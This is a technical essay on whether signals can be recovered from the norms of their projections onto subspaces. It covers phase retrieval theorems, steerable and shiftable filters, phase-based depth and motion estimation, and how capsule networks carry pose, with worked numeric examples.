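Subspaces do not necessarily need more measurements than vectors, even though each norm leaves more possible projections. An absolute value leaves two possible projections onto a line, while a norm leaves a circle of possible projections onto a plane. But recovery depends on how many signals fit all the norms together, as Cahill, Casazza and colleagues (2013) point out. *Phase Retrieval By Projections*, their paper, cites a problem in X-ray crystallography as motivation and constructs sets of 2N − 1 subspaces that do phase retrieval.

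Edidin (2015) shows in *Projections and Phase retrieval* that any set of subspaces of a real space does phase retrieval exactly when, for every nonzero x, the projections P₁x, …, P_Kx span the whole space.

The proof is short. If the projections of some x do not span, there is a nonzero y perpendicular to all of them. Then

‖Pᵢ(x ± y)‖² = ‖Pᵢx‖² ± 2⟨Pᵢx, y⟩ + ‖Pᵢy‖²,

and the middle term is zero, so x + y and x − y have identical norms. In the other direction, if x and y have identical norms, then

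⟨Pᵢ(x − y), x + y⟩ = ‖Pᵢx‖² − ‖Pᵢy‖² = 0

for every i. The vector x + y is thus perpendicular to every projection of x − y. If x and y differ, those projections span the space, which forces x + y = 0. In complex spaces the criterion is still necessary but no longer sufficient, as Casazza and Tremain (2020) show in *An elementary proof of a fundamental result in real phase retrieval*.

Edidin also proves that 2N − 1 subspaces in general position always do phase retrieval, provided each has dimension less than N. He shows that this is the minimum number when N is one more than a power of two. It is not the minimum in four dimensions, where Zhiqiang Xu found that six subspaces can be enough, rather than seven. The criterion itself shows only that at least N subspaces are needed, because fewer than N projections cannot span N dimensions.

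### Perpendicular blocks and overlapping ones

In four dimensions, the first two coordinates define one plane and the last two define a perpendicular plane. The projections of the signal (3, 4, 5, 12) onto these planes have norms 5 and 13. The signals (5, 0, 13, 0) and (4, 3, 0, −13) give the same norms, because rotating each pair of coordinates independently changes neither norm. Edidin's criterion fails because the two projections of a signal cannot span four dimensions.

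The same happens with any set of perpendicular blocks. If some block has two or more dimensions, there are fewer blocks than dimensions. If every block is a single axis, a signal along one axis has only one nonzero projection. More data from the same blocks cannot help, because the rotations leave every norm unchanged.

When two planes overlap, rotating a signal's projection within one usually changes the norm of its projection onto the other. But overlap alone does not guarantee that the signal can be recovered from these norms. *On phase and norm retrieval by subspaces* (Tran and Huynh, 2026) gives the example of the xz-plane and the yz-plane, which share the z-axis. The signals (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have projections of norm 1 onto both planes, although their lengths are 1 and about 1.41.

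Adding planes removes the ambiguity step by step. For a signal (a, b, c), the three coordinate planes give a² + c², b² + c² and a² + b², and from these sums one can calculate a², b² and c². Only the signs remain open. Now add the planes perpendicular to (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2). Each of their norms, together with the known length of the signal, gives the size of its component along the perpendicular direction, and hence the size of a + 2b + 2c or 2a + b − 2c. If the coordinates have sizes 2, 1 and 3, there are four possibilities, apart from an overall sign:

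| Signal | Size of a + 2b + 2c | Size of 2a + b − 2c |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| (2, 1, −3) | 2 | 11 |
| (2, −1, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| (2, −1, −3) | 6 | 9 |

The first tilted plane does not separate the last two signals, but the second tilted plane does. These five planes do phase retrieval for every signal in three dimensions. They follow a general recipe by Tran and Huynh that combines two orthonormal bases. Four planes would not be enough, because the dimension, three, is one more than a power of two.

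Subspaces can do phase retrieval without sharing a direction. Two random planes in four dimensions meet only at the origin, yet seven of them do phase retrieval. Tran and Huynh prove that if the dimensions of the subspaces add up to 2N − 1, a shared direction makes phase retrieval impossible, because one could then choose orthonormal bases that use the shared vector twice, leaving at most 2N − 2 different vectors, which is too few. The subspaces must not split into two mutually perpendicular families, because one could then reverse the sign of the signal's component in one family's span without changing any norm.

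### When the norms determine only the length

Norm retrieval, which recovers only the signal's length, is a weaker goal, but it can also fail. Perpendicular subspaces that together fill the space achieve it by Pythagoras, so norms of 5 and 13 give a squared length of 25 + 169 = 194. Tran and Huynh show that subspaces whose dimensions add up to N, the dimension of the full space, do norm retrieval only if they are all perpendicular to each other. Two subspaces smaller than the full space do it only if each contains exactly the vectors perpendicular to the other.

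A slight tilt therefore makes the calculation fail. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in the plane, the signals (5, 0) and (5, −7.5) both give absolute values of 5 and 3, although the second signal is nearly twice as long.

Tran and Huynh prove that if the dimensions of the subspaces add up to less than 2N − 1 and the subspaces fail at norm retrieval, they still fail after any sufficiently small change. When the subspaces are larger, a few can be enough. For any N, the norms of a signal's projections onto three well-chosen subspaces of dimension N − 1 determine the signal's length.

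The signal's length matters because, together with the norm of the projection onto a subspace, it gives the norm of the projection onto the perpendicular complement, as in the five-plane example. Without the length, the two norms are not interchangeable. Edidin discusses an example from Cahill and colleagues in which five subspaces of three-dimensional space do phase retrieval but their perpendicular complements do not.

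### Unique, stable and computable

A theorem that the norms determine a signal does not guarantee that one can find it from slightly inaccurate norms. For that, signals that are far apart must have clearly different norms. Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, express this requirement as

A · d(x, y) ≤ ‖p(x) − p(y)‖,

where p(x) is the list of norms and d(x, y) is the smaller of ‖x − y‖ and ‖x + y‖. If A is positive, recovery is unique, and errors in the norms grow by a factor of at most 1/A. They derive a value of A for L2 pooling, but it requires a search over every choice of axes in every pool and every way of splitting the resulting vectors, and they concede that it is not easy to use.

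If A is small, a small measurement error can make recovery fail, even when the exact norms determine the signal up to sign. In the earlier example in the plane, suppose the third vector is changed from (1, 1) to (1, 0.01). The three vectors still do phase retrieval. But the signals (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart, now give 1.01 and 0.99 on the third vector, where they previously gave 2 and 0. They agree on the other two vectors, so an error of 0.01 is enough to confuse them.

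Finding the signal is a separate problem, even when the norms are exact. The oldest method, which Gerchberg and Saxton published in 1972, starts with a guess and alternates between two steps. It rescales the guess's projection onto each subspace to the measured norm, then finds the signal whose projections best fit the rescaled ones. The method often works from a good starting point, but Bruna and colleagues knew of no guarantee that it converges to the right answer. Convergence is hard to guarantee because the projections with a given norm form a sphere, which is not convex. For example, (5, 0) and (−5, 0) both have norm 5, but their midpoint has norm 0.

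Another approach avoids this problem by treating the products xᵢxⱼ as the unknowns. Each squared norm xᵀPx is a weighted sum of these products, so the equations are linear, but there are N(N + 1)/2 unknowns. The products all come from a single vector, so their matrix has rank one, and using this fact reduces the number of equations needed. Finding a rank-one matrix that satisfies the equations is computationally hard in general, so practical methods look for the matrix with the smallest trace that satisfies them instead.

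### Reconstructions from model complex cells

Gabor wavelets are short waves at a range of sizes and orientations, and their magnitudes are the outputs of quadrature pairs. *Image Reconstruction from Gabor Magnitudes* (Wundrich, von der Malsburg and Würtz, 2002) proves that these magnitudes determine almost every image up to sign, apart from its average brightness, provided the image contains no frequencies too high for the spacing of the filters. In practice, this means sampling twice as densely in each direction as would be needed if the phases were known. The paper's rule of thumb is that four complex cells at slightly different positions can replace the four simple cells that would together represent one even and one odd output.

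They also reconstructed three pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, starting from random noise and using only the magnitudes at eight scales and 16 orientations. The pictures became recognizable after about ten iterations. During the reconstruction, different parts of a picture could settle on opposite signs and then compete. After 1,300 iterations the pictures were very close to the originals, with slight errors in the grey levels of uniform areas, though one was reconstructed as a negative.

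"Almost every image" refers to all possible pixel patterns, of which natural images are a tiny fraction. Wundrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that natural images are exceptions, because small changes to a natural image give another natural image, but they have no proof. Their reconstructions also used several hundred magnitudes for every original pixel. They report that Shams and von der Malsburg, in *The role of complex cells in object recognition* (2002), adjusted an image by gradient descent to reduce an error measure and obtained nearly perfect results on images restricted to a band of frequencies.

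Real complex cells output spikes rather than magnitudes. Lazar, Ukani and Zhou (2018), in *Sparse Functional Identification of Complex Cells from Spike Times*, simulated 19 complex cells, each with a quadrature pair of filters followed by a mechanism that accumulates energy and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The time between two spikes gives the total energy over that interval, so each interval provides one equation about the stimulus.

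The stimuli were signals in time with 41 dimensions, so treating the products as independent unknowns would require at least 861 spikes. Lazar and colleagues instead minimized the trace, and tested 6,570 stimuli that each produced between 20 and 220 spikes. As the number of spikes grew, the method went quite abruptly from almost never recovering the stimulus to almost always recovering it perfectly, up to sign. This took far fewer than 861 spikes, and the number of spikes required grew only slightly faster than the number of dimensions.

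Decoding also worked with five model cells that had a more realistic spiking mechanism, and random variation in the thresholds degraded the results gradually. These simulations show that phase-invariant cells can jointly preserve phase, but the decoder used every cell's exact filters and thresholds, so they do not show that a brain extracts it.

### Pooling layers and knowledge of the signals

Bruna and colleagues asked the same question about layers of artificial neural networks. They call the norm of a pool the "what", which measures how strongly a template is present, and the direction within the pool the "where", which describes the template's position or pose. If the pools overlap enough, every discarded "where" can be recovered from the "whats". They prove that 2N − 1 random pools suffice for the L2 norm, in line with the theorem for subspaces, and that 4N suffice for L1 and max pooling.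 Pool size affects how stable recovery is, but not whether it is possible.

They then tried to recover real data from pools of two filters. They measured success by the squared cosine between the original and recovered signals, which is 1 for a perfect match. To start the alternating method, they found the ten training examples with the most similar norms and used the main direction those examples had in common.

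| Data | Dimensions | 2N − 1 | Norms used | With training examples | Standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 199 | 130 | 1 (exact) | 0.48 |
| Photographic patches | 256 | 511 | 330 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

In both cases the number of norms was well below 2N − 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers every vector in the space and digits and photographs occupy a small part of it. The standard algorithm was given no examples. L1, L2 and max pooling were about equally hard to invert. Setting negative filter outputs to zero before pooling made recovery from random starting points easier. It can also determine the signal's overall sign, because a signal and its negative then activate different filters.

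Knowing what form the signals take can make recovery possible even when the blocks are perpendicular. Suppose that signals in six dimensions always have the form (s, 0, t, 0, s + t, 0), and that the blocks are the three successive pairs of coordinates. The norms are |s|, |t| and |s + t|, which determine s and t up to a common sign. Rotating the signal within a block preserves the norms but generally breaks this form, so rotations cause no ambiguity beyond that sign.

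*The generalized phase retrieval problem over compact groups* (2025) studies problems of this kind and conjectures, based on numerical results, that recovery is stable when the signals lie in a suitable linear subspace. *The stability of generalized phase retrieval problem over compact groups* (2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, recovery is stable for signals in generic linear subspaces, sparse signals, outputs of certain neural networks, and signals on smooth curved surfaces of limited size.

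### The scattering transform

The scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012, uses wavelet magnitudes to build a description that tolerates shifts and small distortions. It filters a signal with wavelets at many scales, takes the magnitude of each output at every position, and averages the magnitudes over a window. The averaging produces the tolerance but also removes detail. To keep some of that detail, the transform also applies a second set of wavelets to the unaveraged magnitudes, takes the magnitudes of the results, and averages those. Further layers can repeat these steps.

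For example, the magnitudes (8, 0, 8, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 4) both have an average of 4. A second filter that subtracts neighbouring values gives outputs of size 8 for the first sequence and 0 for the second, so the second layer distinguishes them. The description then includes how energies vary from place to place, as in the texture model of Portilla and Simoncelli.

Whether one can recover the signal depends on the averaging. Before averaging, densely sampled magnitudes may determine the signal up to sign, as in Wundrich and colleagues' theorem. But if the averaging window covers the whole of a signal that wraps around at its ends, no number of layers can restore the signal's position.

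### Counting the norms in a sparse code

The same arithmetic applies to dictionaries that describe a network's activations with subspaces. Suppose a dictionary for 768-dimensional activations has 4,096 blocks of width 6, with 20 blocks active at a time. The blocks have 24,576 coordinates in total, 32 times as many as the activation, so the blocks cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

The norms of all 4,096 blocks would far outnumber the 1,535 that suffice for subspaces in general position, so counting alone does not rule out recovering the activation up to sign. Recovery would still require an algorithm that uses the rank-one condition, because the squared norms give only 4,096 linear equations in the 295,296 products of coordinates, far too few to determine them otherwise.

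A sparse code provides much less information. Its 20 norms stand for 120 coordinates, so 100 numbers are missing even if one knows which blocks are active. Suppose the activation is a combination of active blocks that together span 120 dimensions. By Edidin's criterion, not every such activation can be recovered from the 20 norms, because 20 projections of a vector cannot span 120 dimensions.

The inactive blocks add little to this. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses a gate that keeps a fixed number of blocks with the largest norms, so we learn only that an inactive block's norm was no larger than the smallest one reported. Unless there is a tie, these inequalities still hold after a small change to the activation, so they can exclude distant alternatives but cannot reduce the number of missing dimensions.

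The theorems also assume orthogonal projections, which a trained encoder doesn't necessarily compute. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, and the squared norm of the result is xᵀEᵀEx. This squared norm can weight some directions in the block more than others, as it does for a pair of filters 60° apart.

Edidin's proof still works if one replaces each P with the corresponding EᵀE, so one could in principle test the spanning condition for a trained dictionary. The guarantee for subspaces in general position is harder to extend to this case, because training may align many blocks with the same few directions and cover other directions poorly. If the encoder adds a constant to its outputs, the squared norm is no longer a quadratic form, so the criterion does not apply as it stands.

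## Can the position inside a subspace be read as a continuous variable?

The angle of a projection within a plane can measure an orientation, a shift or a size if changing that variable rotates the projection within the plane without pushing it out. Two fixed filters are then enough to measure every intermediate value. In larger subspaces, the same change usually rotates the projection in several planes at different rates, so a single norm discards much more than the pattern's pose (its position, orientation or size).

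### Steering a filter

A simple edge filter is the slope of a round bell curve, or Gaussian, exp(−(x² + y²)). Its slope in the horizontal direction is

G₀ = −2x exp(−(x² + y²)),

which is positive on one side and negative on the other. The slope in the vertical direction, G₉₀, has −2y in place of −2x. To turn G₀ through an angle θ, replace x with x cos θ + y sin θ. The bell curve itself is round, so turning it changes nothing, and

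G_θ = cos θ · G₀ + sin θ · G₉₀.

Filtering is linear, so the same weights apply to the outputs. If the two filters give 3 and 4 at some point in an image, we can calculate that the filter at 30° would give 0.87 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.6 without applying it. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, developed this technique for oriented filters in general.

The output at any angle θ is 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ = 5 cos(θ − 53.1°). Its peak is 5, at 53.1°. The norm of (3, 4) is therefore the strength of the edge, and the arctangent of 4/3 is the direction in which brightness changes fastest. The signs of the two outputs also matter, because (−3, −4) has the same ratio but the opposite direction. If the image turns by 20° around that point, the outputs become 1.45 and 4.78. The norm is still 5, and the angle is now 73.1°. The pair of outputs is equivariant to rotation, a property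 that equivariant networks build into their layers.

### How many filters a pattern needs

Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, gives the general condition. Describe the filter by the distance r from its centre and the angle φ around it, and write its values as a sum of waves around each circle:

f(r, φ) = Σₙ aₙ(r) e^{inφ}.

Rotating the filter by θ only multiplies its nth wave by e^{−inθ}, so every rotated copy is a mixture of the same waves. The minimum number of basis filters is therefore the number of waves with a nonzero coefficient aₙ, counting positive and negative n separately.

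| Filter | Values of n | Basis filters |
|---|---|---|
| First derivative of a Gaussian | ±1 | 2 |
| Second derivative | 0, ±2 | 3 |
| Any profile in r times cos³φ | ±1, ±3 | 4 |
| Fourth derivative | 0, ±2, ±4 | 5 |

For the second derivative, which responds to lines, the basis can consist of copies at θⱼ = 0°, 60° and 120°. The weights are then

kⱼ(θ) = ⅓[1 + 2 cos 2(θ − θⱼ)].

At θ = 30°, the weights on the three filters are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Averaging the two nearest filters would therefore be wrong, because the exact answer also includes the third filter with a negative weight.

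The weights depend on which waves are present but not on their strength. Freeman compares this with sampling a signal, where a limited range of frequencies needs only a limited number of samples. A filter more sharply tuned for orientation contains more waves and so needs a larger basis, and one with an abrupt cut-off would need an infinite basis.

Lindeberg (2013) reports in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* that Gaussian derivatives also resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. Lindeberg argues that a visual system should use families of filters that are closed under common image transformations, so that it can match its responses to the same object across different views.

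### From rotation to shifts and changes of size

*Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) extends steering from rotation to other variables. It calls a set of filter outputs shiftable in position if weighted sums of the outputs at a few fixed positions give the output at any position in between. The algebra is the same as for rotation, because sliding a filter changes only each component wave's phase. The number of positions must be at least the number of frequencies in the filter. The smallest case is a sine and cosine of one frequency.

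They also prove that, for evenly spaced positions, the outputs are shiftable if and only if their summed energy stays constant when any input is shifted. So the same condition that makes the energy invariant also makes the position readable from the separate outputs.

Orthogonal wavelet transforms, which have only as many coefficients as the signal has samples, fail this condition. Simoncelli and colleagues started with a signal that matched a single wavelet, so only one coefficient was nonzero. When they shifted the signal by one sample, its energy spread over many coefficients in several frequency bands.

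The same method handles changes of size if frequency is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a change of size becomes a shift. Doubling the size of a pattern, for example, halves all its frequencies and moves it down one octave. The logarithm is undefined at zero frequency, so Simoncelli and colleagues altered it near there, and their filters are only approximately enlarged copies of one another. They interpolated the outputs at 128 sizes from six such filters. Perona's *Steerable-Scalable Kernels for Edge Detection and Junction Analysis* approximates a whole family of rotated and resized filters with a small basis.

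No transform can sample both position and size sparsely and be exactly shiftable in both. Sampling sparsely in position requires filters with a strictly limited range of frequencies, which extend indefinitely in space, while sampling sparsely in size requires filters of limited extent. Position and orientation don't conflict in this way. Simoncelli and colleagues built an image transform that is shiftable in both, but its output has 5⅓ times as many numbers as the image has pixels.

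### Depth and motion from phase

Stereo vision needs precise positions. A point in a scene appears at slightly different places in the left and right images, and the difference, called disparity, is inversely proportional to the point's distance. Fleet and Jepson, in *Stability of Phase Information*, analyse methods that apply a quadrature pair to both images and estimate the disparity as

d = (φ_L − φ_R)/k,

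where φ_L and φ_R are the two phases and k is the local frequency. With a wavelength of 8 pixels, k is 45° per pixel, so a phase difference of 9° corresponds to a disparity of 0.2 pixels. The method needs no edges or other features to match, and it gives an estimate almost everywhere in the image. Smooth differences in lighting have little effect because they mainly change the amplitude.

The true local frequency often differs from the one the filter is tuned to. If the true wavelength is 10 pixels, the same 9° corresponds to 0.25 pixels. In *Phase-based disparity measurement*, Fleet, Jepson and Jenkin (1991) therefore measure the frequency from the slope of the phase, which makes the estimates more accurate.

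A slanted surface causes a different problem because it looks slightly stretched in one view relative to the other. Fleet and Jepson found that phase is mostly stable under small stretches, while amplitude is much less stable. Filters that cover a broader range of frequencies tolerate more stretching, but their phase changes linearly over a shorter distance.

Phase can also be used to measure speed. Fleet and Jepson (1990), in *Computation of component image velocity from local phase information*, follow surfaces of constant phase through a film. If the phase at a point changes by 90° per frame and the wavelength is 8 pixels, the pattern moves 2 pixels per frame. Motion energy leaves out this rate of phase change. One filter pair gives only the component of the velocity at right angles to its stripes, so a later step has to combine several pairs to get the full velocity.

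For *Performance of Optical Flow Techniques*, Barron, Fleet and Beauchemin (1994) implemented nine methods of measuring image motion, including phase-based and energy-based ones, and ran them on the same real and synthetic films. According to *Evaluation and Comparison of Optical Flow Techniques*, a summary of that project, the phase-based methods and those based on brightness gradients were the most reliable. This favours reading the phase over discarding it through pooling, at least among methods from the early 1990s. Fleet had a stake in the result because he had helped design one of the phase-based methods, but the team released its code and test films for others to check.

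### When the angle misleads

The angle is unreliable when the norm is small and undefined when the norm is zero. An error of 0.5 in the second output changes the angle by 5.7° if the outputs are (5, 0), but by 45° if they are (0.5, 0).

Such zeros occur even in images full of detail, wherever the waves within a filter's range cancel. *Phase singularities in scale-space* (Jepson and Fleet, 1991) calls these points phase singularities and describes a simple way to detect the unreliable regions around them. In its later form, the test rejects a point if the local frequency is far from the filter's preferred frequency or if the amplitude changes quickly relative to its value. A threshold on amplitude alone would discard many good measurements along with the unreliable ones. But the frequency and amplitude-change test can accept featureless regions where the output is mostly noise, so Fleet and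 Jepson recommend also checking the signal's strength.

Gautama and Van Hulle (2002) use a different safeguard for films in *A Phase-Based Approach to the Estimation of the Optical Flow Field*, rejecting a velocity if the phase does not change linearly over time. Barron and colleagues found some measure of confidence crucial for all nine of their methods.

The phase angle can identify shifts only up to half a wavelength in either direction, because a grating looks the same after a shift of one wavelength. With a wavelength of 8 pixels, a disparity of 5 pixels turns the phase by 225°, which is indistinguishable from −135°, so the formula gives −3 pixels. The usual remedy is to get a rough estimate from long wavelengths and use it to choose among the candidates at shorter ones.

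Symmetric patterns repeat early under rotation too. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, and a plus sign with equal arms after a quarter turn. Freeman measures the orientation of lines and edges alike by computing the energy of a quadrature pair turned to each angle θ:

E(θ) = C₁ + C₂ cos 2θ + C₃ sin 2θ + …

The orientation is approximately half the angle of the vector (C₂, C₃), and the vector's length gives the orientation's strength. The halving is needed because the energy repeats every 180°. It repeats even for a pattern without that symmetry, such as the end of a line, because rotating either filter by 180° gives the same filter or its negative, so the squared response is the same.

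Two overlapping patterns also produce a single angle, which may match neither pattern. If one edge gives outputs of (5, 0) and another gives (0, 5), together they give (5, 5), which looks like a single stronger edge at 45°. When two equally strong lines cross at right angles, their contributions to (C₂, C₃) point in opposite directions and cancel. Freeman's method found no dominant orientation at such crossings.

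The full curve E(θ) can show both orientations, but broadly tuned filters respond to both lines at once, and squaring the summed responses creates cross terms that can put peaks at the wrong angles. Freeman describes two solutions. The first uses filters based on the fourth derivative, which are narrow enough to separate the lines of a cross, but a quadrature pair of them needs 11 basis filters, compared with 7 for the second derivative. The second keeps the broad filters and blurs their energies over neighbouring positions. The cross terms fluctuate with position and largely average out, while the energies of the separate lines remain. Both solutions blur the position of the crossing, especially when the two orientations are close together.

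### Subspaces with several planes

In a subspace of more than two dimensions, a shift rarely turns the whole projection by a single angle. Suppose a four-dimensional subspace consists of two planes, one for waves of frequency 1 and one for waves of frequency 2. Shifting a pattern by s cycles of the longer wave turns its projection by s cycles in the first plane and 2s cycles in the second. The patterns in the table all have a projection norm of 5.

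| Pattern | First plane | Second plane | Energies | φ₂ − 2φ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cos x + 4 cos 2x | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | 9 and 16 | 0° |
| The same, shifted by 90° | (0, 3) | (−4, 0) | 9 and 16 | 0° |
| 3 cos x + 4 cos(2x + 90°) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 9 and 16 | 90° |
| 4 cos x + 3 cos 2x | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 16 and 9 | 0° |
| 5 cos x | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 and 0 | none |

Only the second pattern is a shifted copy of the first. The third has the same energy in each plane, but its waves line up differently, and the last two divide the energy differently. Four numbers describe each projection: two energies, the relative phase φ₂ − 2φ₁ and the pose. A shift changes only the pose. The overall norm depends only on the total energy, so it discards the pose and also the relative phase and the division of energy between the planes, neither of which changes under a shift.

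In a single plane, the norm discards only the pose. With m planes rotating at different rates, it also discards 2m − 2 numbers that the transformation does not change. A six-dimensional subspace has three planes, so it loses four such numbers in addition to the pose. Reporting the energy of each plane separately would keep half of these numbers but still lose the other half, which are the relative phases.

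Several planes can also make the pose easier to read. Suppose that two views of a pattern differ by a shift of 100°, and that the planes have frequencies 2 and 3. The first plane turns by 200°, which fits a shift of 100° or 280°. The second turns by 300°, which fits 100°, 220° or 340°. Only 100° fits both. With frequencies 2 and 4, both 100° and 280° would fit. Planes with higher frequencies are more precise, since an error of 6° in the angle of a plane with frequency 3 is an error of only 2° in the shift.

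Some subspaces also contain directions that the transformation does not change. For example, the three second-derivative filters span a plane that turns at twice the rate of the image, along with a ring-shaped pattern that rotation does not change. A round dot at the centre therefore gives a large norm without defining an angle.

Independent subspace analysis and other methods that find a four-dimensional subspace from norms don't show how the subspace divides into planes. Finding the planes requires seeing how projections move when the input changes.

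### The energy of two images together

Energy models can learn from such changes if they receive two images at once. Let p and q be the projections of the two images onto the same plane. If the model adds the filter outputs for both images before squaring, the energy is

‖p + q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² + 2⟨p, q⟩.

The cross term 2⟨p, q⟩ equals 2‖p‖‖q‖ times the cosine of the angle between the projections. That angle is the amount of rotation in the plane between the two images, and it can't be recovered from the norms ‖p‖ and ‖q‖. If both images move together, p and q turn by the same amount and the energy stays the same, so the energy depends on how the pattern changed between the images rather than on its position.

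Memisevic (2012), in *On multi-view feature learning*, builds detectors for particular transformations in this way. A detector for an angle θ uses filters that rotate the first image's projection by θ before adding it to the second image's projection. The energy is largest when the rotation aligns the two projections. For projections p = (5, 0) and q = (3, 4), this happens at θ = 53.1°, the angle between them.

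| Detector's angle θ | Sum of the projections | Energy | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (8, 4) | 80 | 30 |
| 53.1° | (6, 8) | 100 | 50 |
| 90° | (3, 9) | 90 | 40 |
| 180° | (−2, 4) | 20 | −30 |

The detectors at 0° and 90° are enough to recover the angle, since the arctangent of 40/30 is 53.1°. One detector would not be enough, because turns of the same size in opposite directions have the same cosine. Adelson and Bergen's slanted filters apply the same principle to successive moments of a film instead of two images.

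A detector's energy also depends on the content of the images. If either projection is close to zero, the pair contains almost no evidence about the turn in that plane. Memisevic calls this the subspace aperture problem, after the difficulty of judging the motion of an edge seen through a small hole. Dividing by the norms would leave only the angle, but an angle computed from near-zero projections would look as reliable as any other. Memisevic instead evens out the images' contrast and pools detectors across many planes for the same transformation, so that some of them respond whatever the images show.

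These planes exist for a wide class of transformations. Any linear transformation that preserves inner products breaks down into rotations in perpendicular planes, apart from directions that it leaves unchanged or reverses. Two such transformations can share the same planes if applying them in either order gives the same result. This is true of all shifts of a picture that wraps around at its edges, so one set of planes serves every shift, and only the angles differ. It is not true of a shift combined with a rotation. When Memisevic trained a network on pairs of random-dot images, some shifted and some rotated, it learned separate filters for the two kinds of change. When pooling was restricted to pairs of filters, the two filters in each pair were approximately in quadrature.

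The same filters give invariant features when both inputs are the same image, because the angle between the projections is zero and the output for each plane is its energy. Memisevic tested these energies on handwritten digits rotated by random angles, using filters trained only on rotating dots. A simple classifier given the energies did about as well as, or better than, matching each digit to its nearest neighbours among the original training images. With 6,000 training images, it was about as accurate as nearest-neighbour matching with all 12,000. Because the classifier received each plane's energy separately, it could use differences between planes that a single overall norm would have discarded.

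## Should a representation discard pose or carry it along?

Pose is worth carrying until no later step needs to compare the poses of different parts, and then the network can discard it. Geoffrey Hinton used this argument against pooling in 2011 and tried to act on it with capsule networks, which never scaled beyond small images. Networks with the behaviour of pose built into their weights have done better, but whether they beat ordinary networks trained on transformed copies of the data depends on the task.

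### What each kind of code can compute

A transformation g of the input, such as a rotation, changes an equivariant code f by a matrix ρ(g), so

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x)

for every input x and every g in the group. The matrices have to combine as the transformations do, so ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) is always the identity matrix.

Applying any function h that the matrices ρ(g) leave unchanged turns an equivariant code f into an invariant one, since h(f(gx)) = h(ρ(g)f(x)) = h(f(x)). If the matrices are rotations, the norm is such a function. No function r can turn an invariant code q into one that changes with the pose, because q(gx) = q(x) implies r(q(gx)) = r(q(x)).

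Reducing each feature to its norm also discards the angles between features, even though those angles can be invariant too when the whole image rotates.

### Hinton's objection to pooling

In a face, the nose and mouth must be in the right relative position, but pooling blurs both positions before any unit compares them. *Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) grants that pooling is much better than nothing and that one can recognize many objects without knowing exactly where they are. But it argues that telling one person's face from another's depends on precise distances between the parts, which are lost after several rounds of pooling. The neocognitron and HMAX keep a rough arrangement of the parts by pooling over small regions at first, but the tolerance for shifts in position adds up from layer to layer.

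An alternative to discarding pose is a capsule, a small group of units that outputs the probability that a part is present, along with numbers for its pose. The probability should be invariant to changes in pose, and the pose numbers should be equivariant. Each part then predicts the pose of the whole, and the whole is present if the predictions agree.

Suppose the centre of an upright face is at the nose, 3 units above the mouth. A mouth at (10, 4) predicts a centre at (10, 7), and a nose at (10, 7) predicts the same point. Rotating the picture a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin moves the mouth to (−4, 10) and the nose to (−7, 10). The mouth's capsule also outputs its new orientation, which turns the offset from (0, 3) to (−3, 0), so both parts now predict (−7, 10). If the nose had been 3 units too far to one side, the predictions would have disagreed by 3 units in either picture.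 The offset relative to the mouth's own orientation never changes, so the network can store it in its weights. In general, a part's pose is a matrix, and multiplying it by a fixed part-to-whole matrix gives the predicted pose of the whole.

To learn such capsules, Hinton and his coauthors trained a network to shift an image by a given amount (Δx, Δy). Each capsule computes a probability p and a position (x, y) from the image. The network adds the shift to the position, uses the result to generate the capsule's contribution to the output, and multiplies that contribution by p. The output can be correct only if x and y follow the position of whatever the capsule detects, though the training doesn't specify what that should be.

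With 30 capsules and images of handwritten digits, the position outputs shifted by the right amount when the digits moved. A capsule could give a wrong position near the edge of its range, but this does no harm if p falls to zero there. Larger versions handled rotation, scaling and shearing, as well as changes of viewpoint in stereo images of cars, including car models that were not in the training set.

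A capsule can represent only one pose at a time, so it can't correctly represent two copies of the same part within its range. Hinton and colleagues call this a serious weakness. They propose giving low-level capsules small ranges, which makes the problem rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

### Length for presence, direction for pose

The best-known capsule network drops the separate probability. In Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, the length of a capsule's output vector stands for the probability that its object is present, and the direction stands for the pose and other properties. This is the division of labour between projection norm and within-subspace coordinate, except that both go on to the next layer. A "squashing" function keeps the length below 1:

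v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · s/‖s‖.

An input of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.01, and (3, 4) becomes (0.58, 0.77), with length 0.96. The direction stays the same.

Between layers, a procedure called routing assigns each part to a whole. Each capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each capsule above, and each upper capsule squashes a weighted sum of the predictions it receives. The weights start out equal, and three rounds of updates were enough. In each round, a prediction's weight goes up if the prediction has a large inner product with the upper capsule's vector. For a part with two possible wholes and inner products of 0.8 and −0.2, the first round changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27.

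The network for digits had 1,152 capsules of 8 dimensions, followed by ten capsules of 16 dimensions, one per digit. Training pushed the length of the correct digit's capsule vector above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. A small decoder also had to redraw the image from the correct capsule's vector, which discouraged that capsule from discarding the pose. When Sabour and colleagues changed one coordinate at a time, the redrawn digit changed in stroke thickness, slant or width, and one of the 16 coordinates almost always controlled the width. It isn't obvious why a single coordinate should control width, since a capsule's axes are as arbitrary as those of any other subspace.

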